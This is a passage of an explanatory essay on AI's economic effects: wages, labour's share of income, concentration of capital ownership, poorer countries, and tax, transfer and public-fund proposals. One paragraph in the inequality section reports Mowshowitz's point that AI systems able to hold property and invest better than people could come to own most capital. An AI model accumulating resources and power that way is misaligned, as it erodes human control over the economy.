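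Studies of exposed occupations provide a more direct test. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations in 2023 and 2024 and linked the answers to records of pay and hours. They compared people who used chatbots, or whose employers encouraged their use, with similar people who did not. Users saved about 3 per cent of their working time on average, but the effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the data ruled out effects larger than 1 per cent.

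American data are less reassuring. When occupations are ranked by how much of their work generative AI can do, wages in an occupation at the 90th percentile fell by 4.9 per cent relative to those in one at the 10th, with no detectable change in employment. Advertised pay fell by 8.7 per cent and starting pay by 10.8 per cent, and junior workers lost most. People in jobs more exposed to AI also became less likely to move to another employer, and their decisions to leave responded less to pay, which lets employers pay them less without losing them.

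These findings need not conflict. The Danish study compares users with non-users, so it would miss a fall in pay that affected everyone in an occupation. It also ends in 2024. Most of its workers already had jobs, while the largest American losses are in pay for new recruits.

If American wages fell in proportion to exposure, a worker halfway up the ranking would have lost about 2.5 per cent. With output unchanged, a loss of that size across the workforce would lower labour's share by about 1.3 percentage points, a substantial part of the fall since the pandemic. But that calculation assumes the least exposed workers gained nothing. If AI raised demand for electricians or care assistants, as it does in the Anthropic Institute's model, the gap between occupations would be the same but the national loss would be much smaller.

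National data cannot yet show whether AI is lowering labour's share of income. In the Anthropic Institute's modest scenario, AI lowers the share by only 0.6 percentage points by 2030, less than the official figure fell in one quarter of 2026. An effect that small could not be distinguished from the effects of oil shocks and data revisions. The fall of nearly four points in the substantial scenario should be easier to see, although researchers would still have to separate it from a decline that was under way long before AI.

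### Why profits can rise before productivity

The AI boom can raise profits and lower labour's share even if the technology has not yet made anyone more productive, because when a company buys equipment, the seller records the revenue immediately but the buyer spreads the cost over the equipment's life.

Suppose a cloud provider buys $6 billion of servers from a firm that spent $1.5 billion making them, about the same margin as NVIDIA's. The seller's profit rises by $4.5 billion this year. The buyer expects the servers to last six years, so it records only $1 billion of the cost this year. The two companies' combined profits are therefore $3.5 billion higher, even if the servers are not yet in use.

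The effect fades unless the servers earn money. If the provider places the same order every year, its annual depreciation reaches $6 billion by the sixth year, more than the seller's $4.5 billion of profit. The two companies' combined profits are then lower than if neither had taken part in the boom. Faster growth in orders can delay this.

Output rises much less than profits because many of the servers are imported. Roytburg reports that net imports of large computers reached an annual rate of $450 billion in the summer of 2026, compared with about $50 billion a year through 2023. In the national accounts, an imported server counts as investment, but the same amount is subtracted as an import, so its net contribution to GDP is zero. This slightly understates the effect on GDP, because an American company that designs the chips inside still earns its margin in the United States. But most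 of that margin is profit, so it raises the profit share more than it raises pay.

The economist Jason Furman estimated in November 2026 that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3 per cent, or about 0.6 per cent including the effects of the accompanying stock-market boom. He called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

The official productivity figures are consistent with that. Output per hour rose at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, but BLS had first estimated 3.6 per cent. Growth has averaged 2.3 per cent a year since the end of 2019, well above the 1.5 per cent of the previous business cycle but close to the 2.2 per cent average since 1947.

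If customers eventually use the servers to produce more, lower prices could raise real wages even while labour's share stays low. If they do not, depreciation will reduce the profits of the companies that bought the servers, and investment will fall. Labour's share might then rise, as it usually did in recessions before 2000, but only because profits had fallen faster than pay.

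## Who owns the capital: households and countries

The effect of a fall in labour's share on a household depends on what it owns. Suppose an economy has two households, one earning $60,000 a year in wages and the other receiving $40,000 a year from capital. Output then grows by a third, to about $133,000, while labour's share falls from 60 to 45 per cent, much as in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario. The first household still earns $60,000, while the second now receives about $73,000, a rise of 83 per cent.

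If the wage-earning household had also owned a fifth of the capital, its income would have risen by 10 per cent, from $68,000 to about $75,000, while the economy grew by 33 per cent. When labour's share falls, a household's share of national income also falls unless it owns at least as large a share of the country's capital as it earns of the country's wages.

### What Americans own

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the American figure at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Estimates for wealth vary, and a 2023 UBS report, since withdrawn from the web, gave 0.83. For shares in public companies they infer a coefficient well over 0.9 from the way households' holdings were divided in 2023:

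| Households, ranked by wealth | Part of all household-owned public shares |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest half | 1% |

The coefficient would be 0.90 if everyone within each group held the same amount. Because holdings also vary within each group, the true figure must be higher. When companies pay American households an extra $1,000 in dividends, about $540 goes to the richest 1 per cent and $10 to the poorest half.

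In 2022, 42 per cent of families owned no shares, even through a retirement account. Gallup found the same proportion among adults in April 2026, according to The Motley Fool. Beren (2026) reports in *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025* that the proportion of families owning shares directly fell from 21 per cent in 2022 to 19 per cent in 2025, while the typical direct holding rose by 83 per cent to $30,000.

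Rising share prices have widened the wealth gap. The richest 1 per cent held 31.7 per cent of American wealth in the third quarter of 2025, or $55 trillion, nearly as much as the bottom 90 per cent combined (Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026)). A fall in share prices could reverse some of this. By the end of 2025 shares made up a record 33 per cent of household wealth, compared with about 27 per cent at the peak of the dot-com boom (Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026)).

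Incomes have moved the other way, with the median family's real income rising by 7 per cent between the 2022 and 2025 surveys while the average fell by 6 per cent, because incomes near the top fell (Federal Reserve, *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026)). The surveys measure income in 2021 and 2024, so the share boom of 2021 may have inflated the starting point. Young families have the least protection if wages weaken. Their wealth fell between the surveys, while families headed by someone aged 75 or older became the wealthiest age group (ABC News, *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026)).

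About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in property, usually their own home. Trammell and Patel think this is the wrong kind of capital to own, because a cheap house doesn't help make chips, robots or energy. Little of a house's price is for the land itself, since the $411,000 that buys the median American house would also buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. The rest pays for an ageing building and for being near other people, and Trammell and Patel expect both to matter less once machines do the work.

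That may be right in the long run, but over the next few decades a house looks more useful than they suggest. Rognlie traced the long-run rise in capital's net share of income to housing, and home prices in popular cities may keep rising as the economy gets richer. Owner-occupiers are also protected if rents rise faster than wages, unlike tenants with a small portfolio of shares.

### Would inequality keep growing?

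In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), Trammell and Patel argue that inequality will keep growing. In the past, adding machines lowered the return on capital and raised wages, which kept inequality in check. They expect this to stop when machines can replace people. Almost all income would then come from capital and go to those who were richest at the time of the change and their heirs, especially those who saved most.

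Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share could rise a long way but doubts that it would reach 100 per cent. For labour's share to vanish while people still earn something, capital has to grow without limit. Savers add machines only if the return covers the value the machines lose each year plus a reward for waiting, which Albrecht puts at 3 to 5 per cent. An AI chip might lose 30 per cent of its value a year, mostly because better chips replace it. Machines would then have to earn about 33 per cent a year, however many there already were.

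The CES production function shows how demanding this is. If the elasticity of substitution σ is above one, the return on an extra machine falls as machines accumulate, but never below

lowest return = s_K^(σ/(σ − 1)) / (years of output that the capital stock is worth)

where s_K is capital's starting share of income. With a share of 40 per cent and a stock worth three and a half years of output, as in the Anthropic Institute's model, capital starts by earning 11.4 per cent a year before depreciation. If σ is 2, its return can fall to 4.6 per cent. To clear a hurdle of 33 per cent for ever, machines would have to produce about seven times as much for each dollar they cost.

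But the progress that makes old chips obsolete also makes new ones more productive. If it continues, machines will eventually clear any fixed hurdle, and if it stops, the hurdle drops because chips lose value more slowly. So the effect Albrecht describes seems to delay the outcome more than prevent it, provided that σ stays above one and that land and energy do not run short.

Inequality could be extreme even if the capital share stopped at 75 per cent rather than reaching 100. If capital income followed the present distribution of wealth, the richest 1 per cent would receive 24 per cent of all income through their capital alone. If capital income followed the ownership of company shares, they would receive 40 per cent.

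#### Saving

Rich households save a larger fraction of their income than poor ones, and in an automated economy any lasting difference in saving rates compounds. Suppose two families earn 10 per cent a year on their wealth and have no other income. One reinvests 80 per cent of what it earns and the other 40 per cent, so their wealth grows by 8 and 4 per cent a year. The ratio of the first family's wealth to the second's doubles about every 18 years and grows more than fortyfold in a century. In today's economy the first family's investment would also raise the second family's wages, but Trammell and Patel expect automation to remove this correction.

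Trammell and Patel suggest that even if everyone saved at the same rate, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no losses, the Gini coefficient for income would settle at perhaps 0.95. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

#### Returns

Large fortunes have also earned higher returns. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned more than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010, and he attributed this to their ability to hire better managers and invest in more kinds of assets. Moll and colleagues make a similar point about the risk of owning a business.

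Such differences might not survive AI. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* considers the possibility that everyone has an equally good AI adviser, in which case everyone's wealth would grow at the same rate and the existing distribution would freeze. Trammell and Patel agree that investing talent would stop mattering, but they think people with more to spend could still buy better advice.

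Willingness to take risks would matter even if everyone received the same advice. Suppose an investment is equally likely to double or halve each year. Over many years, someone who puts all their money into it will typically end up where they started. Someone who keeps half their money in it and half in cash, rebalancing every year, will multiply their wealth by either 1.5 or 0.75, which averages out to growth of about 6 per cent a year. This is an example of the Kelly rule, which maximises the long-run growth rate of wealth. If only some people invest in roughly this way, Trammell and Patel expect them to end up owning nearly everything.

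#### Private companies

Trammell and Patel also expect unequal returns because fast-growing companies stay private for longer. The share of American corporate capital in private firms rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. These firms increasingly depend on secret technology, which is hard for outsiders to value, so they sell shares mainly to large investors who can examine the firms. Unlike the sultan of Oman, an American saving for retirement through an employer's plan usually cannot buy into a private AI company directly.

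Suppose private firms return 20 per cent a year and public firms return 10. An investor who holds the whole market, 19 per cent of it private, earns 11.9 per cent. After 50 years this investor has more than twice as much as one who started with the same amount but held only public shares. This gap is large but much smaller than the one that different saving rates produce.

Trammell has since played down the problem. In a 2026 conversation with Patel and Imas, Trammell noted that private companies account for well under 20 per cent of the market value of American companies, excluding tiny ones, and guessed that it would become easier to buy a share of the whole economy. AI could cut the cost of the disclosures required of public companies. Anthropic's move to go public fits this view. For the 42 per cent of families who own no shares, the main obstacle is having nothing to invest, which more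 stock-market listings would not change.

#### Heirs

Wars, reckless heirs and large families have broken up fortunes in the past. If a rich person has four children and each of them has four, equal shares leave every grandchild a sixteenth of the fortune. Astral Codex Ten points out that dividing fortunes among heirs breaks them up most effectively when returns are low. At 4 per cent a year, a fortune roughly triples over a 30-year generation, so each of four heirs has less than the parent did. At 10 per cent, it grows seventeenfold, and each heir has more than four times as much as the parent did.

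Even then, splitting an inheritance narrows the gap between families only if the rich have more children than everyone else or marry poorer people. Some rich people might have very many children, especially if technology made that easy, but the fortunes of those who did not would stay whole.

Trammell and Patel also expect fewer fortunes to be wasted. People can already set up trusts that prevent their descendants from spending the capital, and foundations can last indefinitely. American law makes foundations spend at least 5 per cent of their assets a year, but one that earns 20 per cent would still grow quickly. Longer lives would also delay inheritance. Imas replies that industrial magnates have tended to build libraries and seek admiration as well as accumulate wealth. Patel answers that a few who only accumulate would be enough, because their wealth would outgrow everyone else's. The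 arithmetic is plausible, but the argument depends on trustees, courts and governments honouring the same arrangements for centuries, which few have done.

Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, accepts that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's premises, but objects that the whole argument also assumes, without saying so, that people would go on owning the capital and that the law would go on protecting it. If AI systems could hold property and invested better than people, they would end up with most of the capital. Trammell and Patel present their essay as an exploration of what follows if AI makes growth depend on capital alone, so this limits the essay's use as a forecast more than it weakens its logic.

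### Does the gap matter if everyone is rich?

Ben Thompson, who writes about the technology business, asks in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* why it should matter who owns the robots if robots can meet everyone's material wants. He suspects that the real worry is envy, because people judge their lives by comparison with others. But if people still feel envy, he argues, they should also still want other people's company and work, which would keep people employed.

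In a Forethought essay, Trammell replies to part of this by arguing that people can compete for status by owning things as well as by paying for services, as they already do with sports teams, racehorses and space companies. Those who compete through investment would grow richer than those who compete by spending. Two rivals trying to own the most capital could in principle absorb most of the economy's output without hiring anyone.

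Trammell is closer to Thompson on envy itself. In a comment on an Effective Altruism Forum post, Trammell guesses that for most people, much longer lives and a huge supply of excellent goods would outweigh the knowledge that others had more. Mowshowitz reports that Patel, by contrast, finds it hard to justify a world in which the heirs of Google's co-founder Larry Page own galaxies, even if everyone else has an income of $10 million a year.

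Another objection, from the economist Tom Holden, is that inequality in consumption matters rather than inequality in wealth. A billionaire who lives modestly and reinvests the rest consumes no more than a neighbour does. The gap between wealth and consumption is already large, but consumption is still unequal. The economist Mark Zandi estimates that the 10 per cent of Americans with the highest incomes accounted for nearly half of all consumer spending in the second quarter of 2025, according to CBS News.

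Mowshowitz cites a meta-analysis in *Nature* that found no general link between economic inequality and poor well-being or mental health. The finding is a useful check on the assumption that unequal societies are unhappy, but the countries studied had Gini coefficients of 0.63 or less, so it may not apply at 0.95. Well-being surveys also don't measure the consequence Mowshowitz takes most seriously, which is that wealth buys political power. A majority that lives comfortably could lose that comfort if a few owners controlled the government that protected it. This seems a better reason than envy to worry about ownership, and it applies at levels of inequality well below those Trammell and Patel describe.

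### Countries that own little capital

For about 75 years the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Rich countries have to invent something new to grow, while poor ones can import existing machines and methods and put them to use with workers who were producing little. Low wages attract investment. If a seamstress earns $5 a day in one country and $100 in another, a clothing company has good reason to build its factory in the first.

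According to Trammell and Patel, Korinek and Stiglitz pointed out in 2021 that the advantage of low wages disappears when machines can replace workers. If a sewing robot costs $3 a day everywhere, a company may as well put its factory next to its customers. Poor countries would then lose the main thing they have to offer, and each country's income would depend on how much capital its people own.

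Suppose a rich country has ten times the income per person of a poor one and twenty times the capital. If the poor country grows by 5 per cent a year and the rich one by 2, the poor one catches up in about 80 years. If nearly all income instead came from capital that earned the same return everywhere, the income gap would widen from tenfold to twentyfold. It would stay there if both countries saved the same share of their income, and keep growing if the rich country saved a larger share.

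Some countries own something that AI needs. Patel points to South Korea's memory chips, Taiwan's chip factories and the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that chip factories use. All three countries are already rich, and the leading AI developers are concentrated in the United States and China. American firms are building data centres in the Gulf states because energy is cheap there. These countries can charge for access to their oil or factories, but competition from factories elsewhere could eventually eliminate the quasi-rent on chips.

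Natural resources are unlikely to give the poorest countries a large share of world income. Trammell and Patel cite research by Eden and Kuruc (2024) that puts natural resources at around 5 per cent of world income, with few signs of a rise. Even if the poorest countries owned every mine and oil well, they could receive only about that much. They own much less. Foreigners hold about half of South Africa's natural resources, for example. The share would grow if machines multiplied until land and energy became scarce, but there is no reason to expect the poorest countries to own most of the scarce resources.

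Poor countries could still gain as customers. Imas describes a future where cheap AI systems spread and raise what everyone can do, as mobile banking did in Nigeria, where it is more common than in Germany. Open-weight models would help if they stay only six to nine months behind the best models. In a less hopeful future, poor countries cannot afford the hardware, and machines in rich countries make the goods that poor countries used to export. A town's clinic might then have an excellent AI doctor, but residents would earn too little to pay for the medicine.

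Economists do not know which of these is more likely. Imas calls the effect of AI on middle-income developing countries the profession's most neglected question in this field.

Trammell and Imas suggest that poorer countries buy shares in companies worldwide, either through a national investment fund or by subsidising their citizens' purchases. If the gains from AI spread through the whole economy, as the gains from electricity did, an index fund would capture them. If a few companies kept the gains, as happened with social media, a country would need to own shares in those companies. Patel doubts that Nigeria owns much of Anthropic or of the Korean chipmaker SK Hynix.

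A small fund could grow large if returns were high. A fund worth a tenth of a country's yearly income, earning 20 per cent a year with nothing withdrawn, would be worth nearly four years of that income after two decades. At 5 per cent it would be worth about a quarter of one year's income. The plan therefore works best when AI is extremely productive. It does little if machines are good enough to take over export jobs but not good enough to make capital very profitable or goods very cheap. Trammell considers this case narrow, but more dangerous for poor countries than for rich ones.

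Trammell would therefore invest in training as well, in case AI develops slowly. Patel is sceptical, since poor education is one of the reasons some countries are poor. A country can buy foreign shares without having good schools, but its government has to be able to set money aside for twenty years while many of its citizens need it now.

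## Taxes, transfers and public ownership

Governments can change the division of income by taxing some people and paying others, or by acquiring company shares and distributing the dividends. The amount they would need to redistribute depends on both how much output has grown and how far labour's share has fallen.

### How large a transfer workers would need

In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, the total pay of cognitive workers ends 31 per cent lower than it would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 per cent of GDP would make up the loss. The extra output is almost three times as large as the loss, so everyone else could still gain substantially. In their case of so-so automation with scarce capital, making up cognitive workers' lost pay would take 84 per cent of the extra output.

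The table applies this arithmetic to all their cases. Gains and losses are percentages of what GDP would have been without AI, so the extreme loss is 11.5 per cent, which is about 9 per cent of the larger economy with AI.

| Case, in 2030 | Extra GDP | Cognitive workers' loss | Part of the gain needed to restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% | 0.1% | 7% |
| Substantial | 8.3% | 1.7% | 21% |
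| Extreme | 32.4% | 11.5% | 36% |
| So-so automation, scarce capital | 7.2% | 6.0% | 84% |

The economist Alex Tabarrok makes a similar point about growth in Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (September 2026). If labour would have received 60 per cent of income without AI, the transfer that keeps workers as a group on their old path is

transfer as a share of GDP = 60% ÷ (GDP relative to its path without AI) − labour's share

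Suppose labour's share of GDP starts at 60 per cent and AI raises growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year for ten years. GDP is then 2.13 times what it would have been without AI, and workers need only 28 per cent of it to be as well off as they would have been. If their share falls to 22.9 per cent, a transfer of 5.3 per cent of GDP makes up the difference. If AI raises growth only to 2.1 per cent and labour's share falls to 56.6 per cent, the transfer needed is 2.7 per cent of GDP. Labour's share falls about eleven times as far in the first case, but the transfer is only twice as large.

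Tabarrok adds that the government does not need to raise total taxes by 5 per cent of GDP. American payroll taxes, which fall on wages, bring in about 6 per cent of GDP. Replacing them with a tax on all consumption would shift part of the tax burden to people who live on capital income or old wealth.

Tabarrok's formula treats all workers as one household, which hides most of the problem. In the extreme scenario, it gives a transfer of almost zero because electricians and care assistants gain about as much as cognitive workers lose. Cutting payroll taxes would also do little for a laid-off translator, who has no wage to tax and would still pay the consumption tax.

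The transfer may not happen even if the gain is large enough to fund it. Nine per cent of GDP is roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare together. Korinek and colleagues know of no transfer on that scale in response to a new technology, and they point out that American regions hurt by Chinese imports mostly went without compensation.

### Who ends up paying a tax

Whoever sends a tax to the government may pass the cost on by charging more for what they sell or paying less for what they buy. Economists call the final distribution of the burden the tax's incidence.

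In the Anthropic Institute's model, capital earns 11.5 per cent a year, or 6.5 per cent after depreciation. If the government taxes that net return at 10 per cent and savers can get 6.5 per cent abroad, they will keep investing at home only if capital earns 7.2 per cent after depreciation and before tax. The rental price of capital therefore has to rise by about 6 per cent. Each 1 per cent rise lowers wages by two thirds of a per cent, so wages fall by about 4 per cent. That loss is worth 2.5 per cent of GDP, which is also what the tax raises. Workers therefore bear the whole tax, and giving them the revenue would at best restore their original income.

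If capital could neither leave nor shrink, its owners would bear the whole tax. For cases in between, the model's equations imply that

workers' part of the burden ≈ ε / (ε + 0.83)

Here ε is the elasticity of capital supply, and 0.83 is the percentage by which firms cut their use of capital when its rental price rises by 1 per cent. Workers bear 55 per cent of the tax when ε is 1 and 78 per cent when it is 3.

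A capital tax helps workers most when firms find it hard to add capital, which is also when AI is most likely to lower wages. But the supply of capital responds more to a tax over decades than over a few years, so a tax that falls on owners at first may fall on wages later.

The owner bears a tax on economic rent. The tenant of a plot beside a railway station already pays what the location is worth, and the landlord cannot move the plot, so the landlord cannot pass the tax on. The same is true of radio spectrum and of a lasting monopoly. If the government takes half the profit of a town's only pharmacist, the most profitable price stays the same, so the pharmacist has no reason to raise it.

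Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, warn that high returns may only look like rent. A chip designer's margin may repay years of risky research, and taxing it heavily would discourage further research. They suggest that a cash-flow tax could in theory separate the two. If the rate is 25 per cent and a firm buys a $40,000 van, the firm deducts the full price at once, which saves $10,000 in tax, and later pays a quarter of what the van earns. The government has in effect bought a quarter of the van. An investment that would just cover its costs without the tax still covers them with it, so the tax takes money only from returns above that level. The difficulty is that the government must also refund firms that make losses.

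Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78 per cent, and since 2022 the larger part of that tax has been roughly a tax on cash flow, with investment deducted immediately. The companies have kept drilling, but AI developers, unlike oil fields, can move to another country.

### When wages stop being the main tax base

Rich countries raise much of their revenue from wages. Korinek and Lockwood derive the most that a tax on labour can collect, assuming an elasticity of substitution of one between capital and labour:

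greatest revenue as a share of output = s_L / (1 + η × s_L)

where s_L is labour's share and η is the percentage by which people work more when their pay after tax rises by 1 per cent. With η at 0.5, for illustration:

| Labour's share | Tax rate that raises the most | Revenue as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 45% | 82% | 37% |
| 23% | 90% | 21% |
| 10% | 95% | 10% |

All American taxes total about 25 per cent of GDP. If labour's share were 23 per cent, even a 90 per cent tax on wages would not raise as much.

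The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026) thinks the worry that a falling labour share will reduce tax revenue is overdone. In its model, labour's share would have to drop from 57 to about 52 per cent in a single year for revenue to fall, and growth would restore it a year later. That is right for revenue in dollars, but revenue also has to keep up with the economy, because a richer country pays its nurses and pensioners more and would face more demands for help.

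Budget estimates for the United States show that faster productivity growth reduces federal debt less when all the gains go to capital owners than when part of them goes to pay, because the government taxes capital income more lightly. World Commerce Review's *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy* estimates that if productivity grows half a percentage point faster each year and the gains go to the pay and investments of the richest fifth, federal debt after thirty years is lower by 49 per cent of GDP. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) assumes that productivity grows a full percentage point faster. It estimates that debt would be lower by 94 per cent of GDP if part of the gains went to pay, but by no more than 49 per cent if they all went to capital owners.

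### Taxing consumption

Korinek and Lockwood would replace much of the lost revenue with a tax on consumption. If you have $100,000 and the tax takes a fifth of what you spend, you can buy $80,000 worth of goods now, or save the money for a year at 5 per cent interest and buy $84,000 worth. Waiting still adds 5 per cent, so the tax does not discourage saving, whereas a tax on the interest would. People who live on inherited wealth would also pay, since the tax amounts to a tax on wages plus a one-time tax on existing wealth. Most rich countries have a value-added tax that could serve as a base, though the American federal government has none. Replacing every American tax this way would require adding a tax of about 37.5 per cent to prices.

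Poor households spend a larger share of their income than rich ones, so a consumption tax reduces inequality only if it funds a cash transfer. A harder objection is that a billionaire who reinvests everything pays none of this tax until they spend the money, and meanwhile keeps the power that comes with owning companies.

Korinek and Lockwood consider the extreme case in which AI systems, or owners who already have all they want, reinvest nearly all output. Only a tax on capital would then bring people much income. They compare setting this tax to harvesting a forest, where cutting more now leaves less to grow. In the simplest version of their model, the best yearly tax rate on the capital stock equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 per cent. A stock that would otherwise grow by 20 per cent a year would then grow by about 15 per cent. If people are less willing to postpone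 consumption, the best rate is about 11 per cent. The calculation assumes that a government could still collect the tax from the owners of nearly everything.

### Taxing capital, land and machines

The case for taxing capital in an ordinary economy is that capital income goes mostly to the rich. Besides the question of who ultimately bears the tax, the main objection is that capital and reported profits move abroad easily. Dynan and colleagues describe two American approaches. Liscow would raise existing rates and end the rule that lets heirs escape income tax on gains made before they inherit. He estimates that the tax system already reaches about 60 per cent of the economic income of the top 0.1 per cent. Saez and Zucman want to tax wealth and have backed a proposed Californian tax of 5 per cent on billionaires' wealth, spread over five years. They estimate that these billionaires paid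 only 0.2 per cent of their wealth a year in personal income tax from 2023 to 2025.

Land cannot move, so a land tax avoids both objections. But natural resources still account for only a small share of income, and assessors have to separate the value of a plot from the value of the buildings on it. Most American property taxes apply to both, so they also discourage building. Estonia taxes only the land, at low rates.

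A tax on robots or computing hardware is a narrower capital tax. It raises the cost of the machines that could make goods cheaper, and firms can avoid it by running their computers elsewhere. The best argument for such a tax is that it might change what engineers invent. Research by Korinek and Stiglitz suggests that if redistribution is costly, a government may do better to tax technologies that replace workers and so encourage ones that assist them. This argument seems strongest for so-so automation, where society gives up little output by keeping the worker. Once machines can do nearly everything, there are few worker-assisting technologies left to encourage.

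A token tax, charged on the text or images that an AI model produces, could work as a consumption tax if it exempted business customers. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, rank it last among the policies they compare. In their model, AI software becomes so abundant that its share of income falls to zero, while computers and robots stay scarce and receive nearly all income. A tax on software would therefore tax almost nothing. This result depends on software remaining cheap to copy and on rivals catching up. If one developer kept a lasting lead, a good part of income would still go to its software.

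### Cash

The government could hand out the revenue as a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. This is simple and reaches people whom unemployment insurance misses, but it is very expensive. Dynan and colleagues estimate that giving every American $15,000 a year, slightly below the poverty line for a single person, would cost over $5 trillion annually, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest. Funding it from existing programmes instead would shift support from the elderly, the disabled and families with children towards people who have none of those needs.

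Trials of such payments have mostly found small effects on how much people work, though critics reply that the sums were small or the trials old. If firms no longer need many workers, this effect matters less, and what people lose besides pay may matter more. In a survey of 12,000 Americans, 67 per cent thought a future in which most people had no job would be mostly bad, and more preferred guaranteed public jobs (39 per cent) to a monthly payment (31 per cent). In an experiment with refugees, employment improved well-being more than cash alone did, and two thirds of those employed would have kept working for a time without pay. Dynan and colleagues suggest that public jobs caring for the elderly and children could expand quickly.

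Growiec and colleagues add that the payment must grow with capital income. A fixed payment worth a tenth of average income today would be worth less than 4 per cent of average income after ten years of 10 per cent annual growth.

### Shares instead of cash

Universal basic capital would give people shares, or a claim on a public fund, instead of cash payments. Growiec and colleagues rate it, along with a basic income funded by capital taxes, as the most durable policy because its dividends rise automatically with capital income. They add that people must not be able to sell their claims. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, and many sold them cheaply to buyers who became very rich.

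A 2025 American law puts $1,000 into an investment account for each child born from 2025 to 2028. At a real return of 7 per cent a year, that grows to about $3,400 by age 18.

A government that taxes corporate profits at 21 per cent resembles a shareholder with 21 per cent of the company and no vote. Dynan and colleagues explain why owning the shares could still be different. Companies shift profits to low-tax countries to benefit their shareholders, who would now include the government. People may also see a dividend as income from something they own rather than as charity. Congress can cut a tax rate with a narrow majority, but giving up a fund that holds shares would be harder.

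Alaska's experience supports only part of this, because the state's savings have proved secure but its payments to residents have not. Since 1976 its constitution has required the state to save at least a quarter of its mineral royalties in a permanent fund, and since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend, which was $1,000 in 2025. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the dividend to help fill a budget gap. The state's supreme court upheld the veto, and politicians have argued over the amount every year since.

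Norway's fund, worth roughly $2 trillion, pays no dividends to individuals. The government spends about 3 per cent of it a year on public services. The fund invests only abroad, across thousands of companies, and may not hold more than a tenth of the votes in any of them. A fund that held only AI companies would be much riskier, and it would be worth least after an AI crash.

### Proposals for AI companies

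US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in June 2026 that would take half the shares of every company with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue and put them in a public fund. Quartz (2026) reports that Sanders values the fund at about $7 trillion, and that a seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares against decisions that harm the public. If the fund paid out 4 per cent a year, each American would receive about $820, one eighteenth of a $15,000 basic income.

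Sixty-nine per cent of Americans surveyed supported moving half of AI companies' stock into a public fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). President Trump has also shown interest in public stakes (PYMNTS, 2026, *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes*), and the US government already owns part of the chipmaker Intel. In Britain, the MP Liam Byrne proposed a National AI Dividend Fund (Byrne, 2026, *A Piece of the Machine*).

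AI companies have made proposals too. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) mentions an industrial policy document from OpenAI and an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei has also told billionaires that it is in their interest to support a well-designed progressive tax, because otherwise an angry public will impose a bad one. A related idea is the windfall clause, a company's voluntary promise to share exceptional profits. The promise costs the company nothing while its profits are ordinary, and a court would have to enforce it once the company had become extremely rich.

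Cameron objects that AI companies are nothing like the industries behind the Norwegian and Alaskan funds. One clear difference is that both governments already had a claim on the oil, while investors paid for the AI companies. Korinek and Lockwood note that an unexpected levy on existing wealth does not discourage investment already made, but investors may then expect another. If they thought the government would take half their shares once every twenty years, they would want an annual return about 3.5 percentage points higher to invest.

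Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, argues that a government with a large stake in AI companies would have reason never to let them fail, and would lose money by enforcing safety rules that cut their profits. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies may want a public stake as insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, respond to critics of public stakes by arguing that they also bring civic benefits.

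Buying shares at the market price, as Norway does, avoids the threat of confiscation but transfers much less to the public. The price already reflects the profits investors expect, so the public gains only a normal return unless AI turns out to be more profitable than expected. Such a fund is closer to insurance than to redistribution, because it would pay out most if capital took a far larger share of the economy's income than investors now expect. The government would have to buy the shares before those expectations rose.
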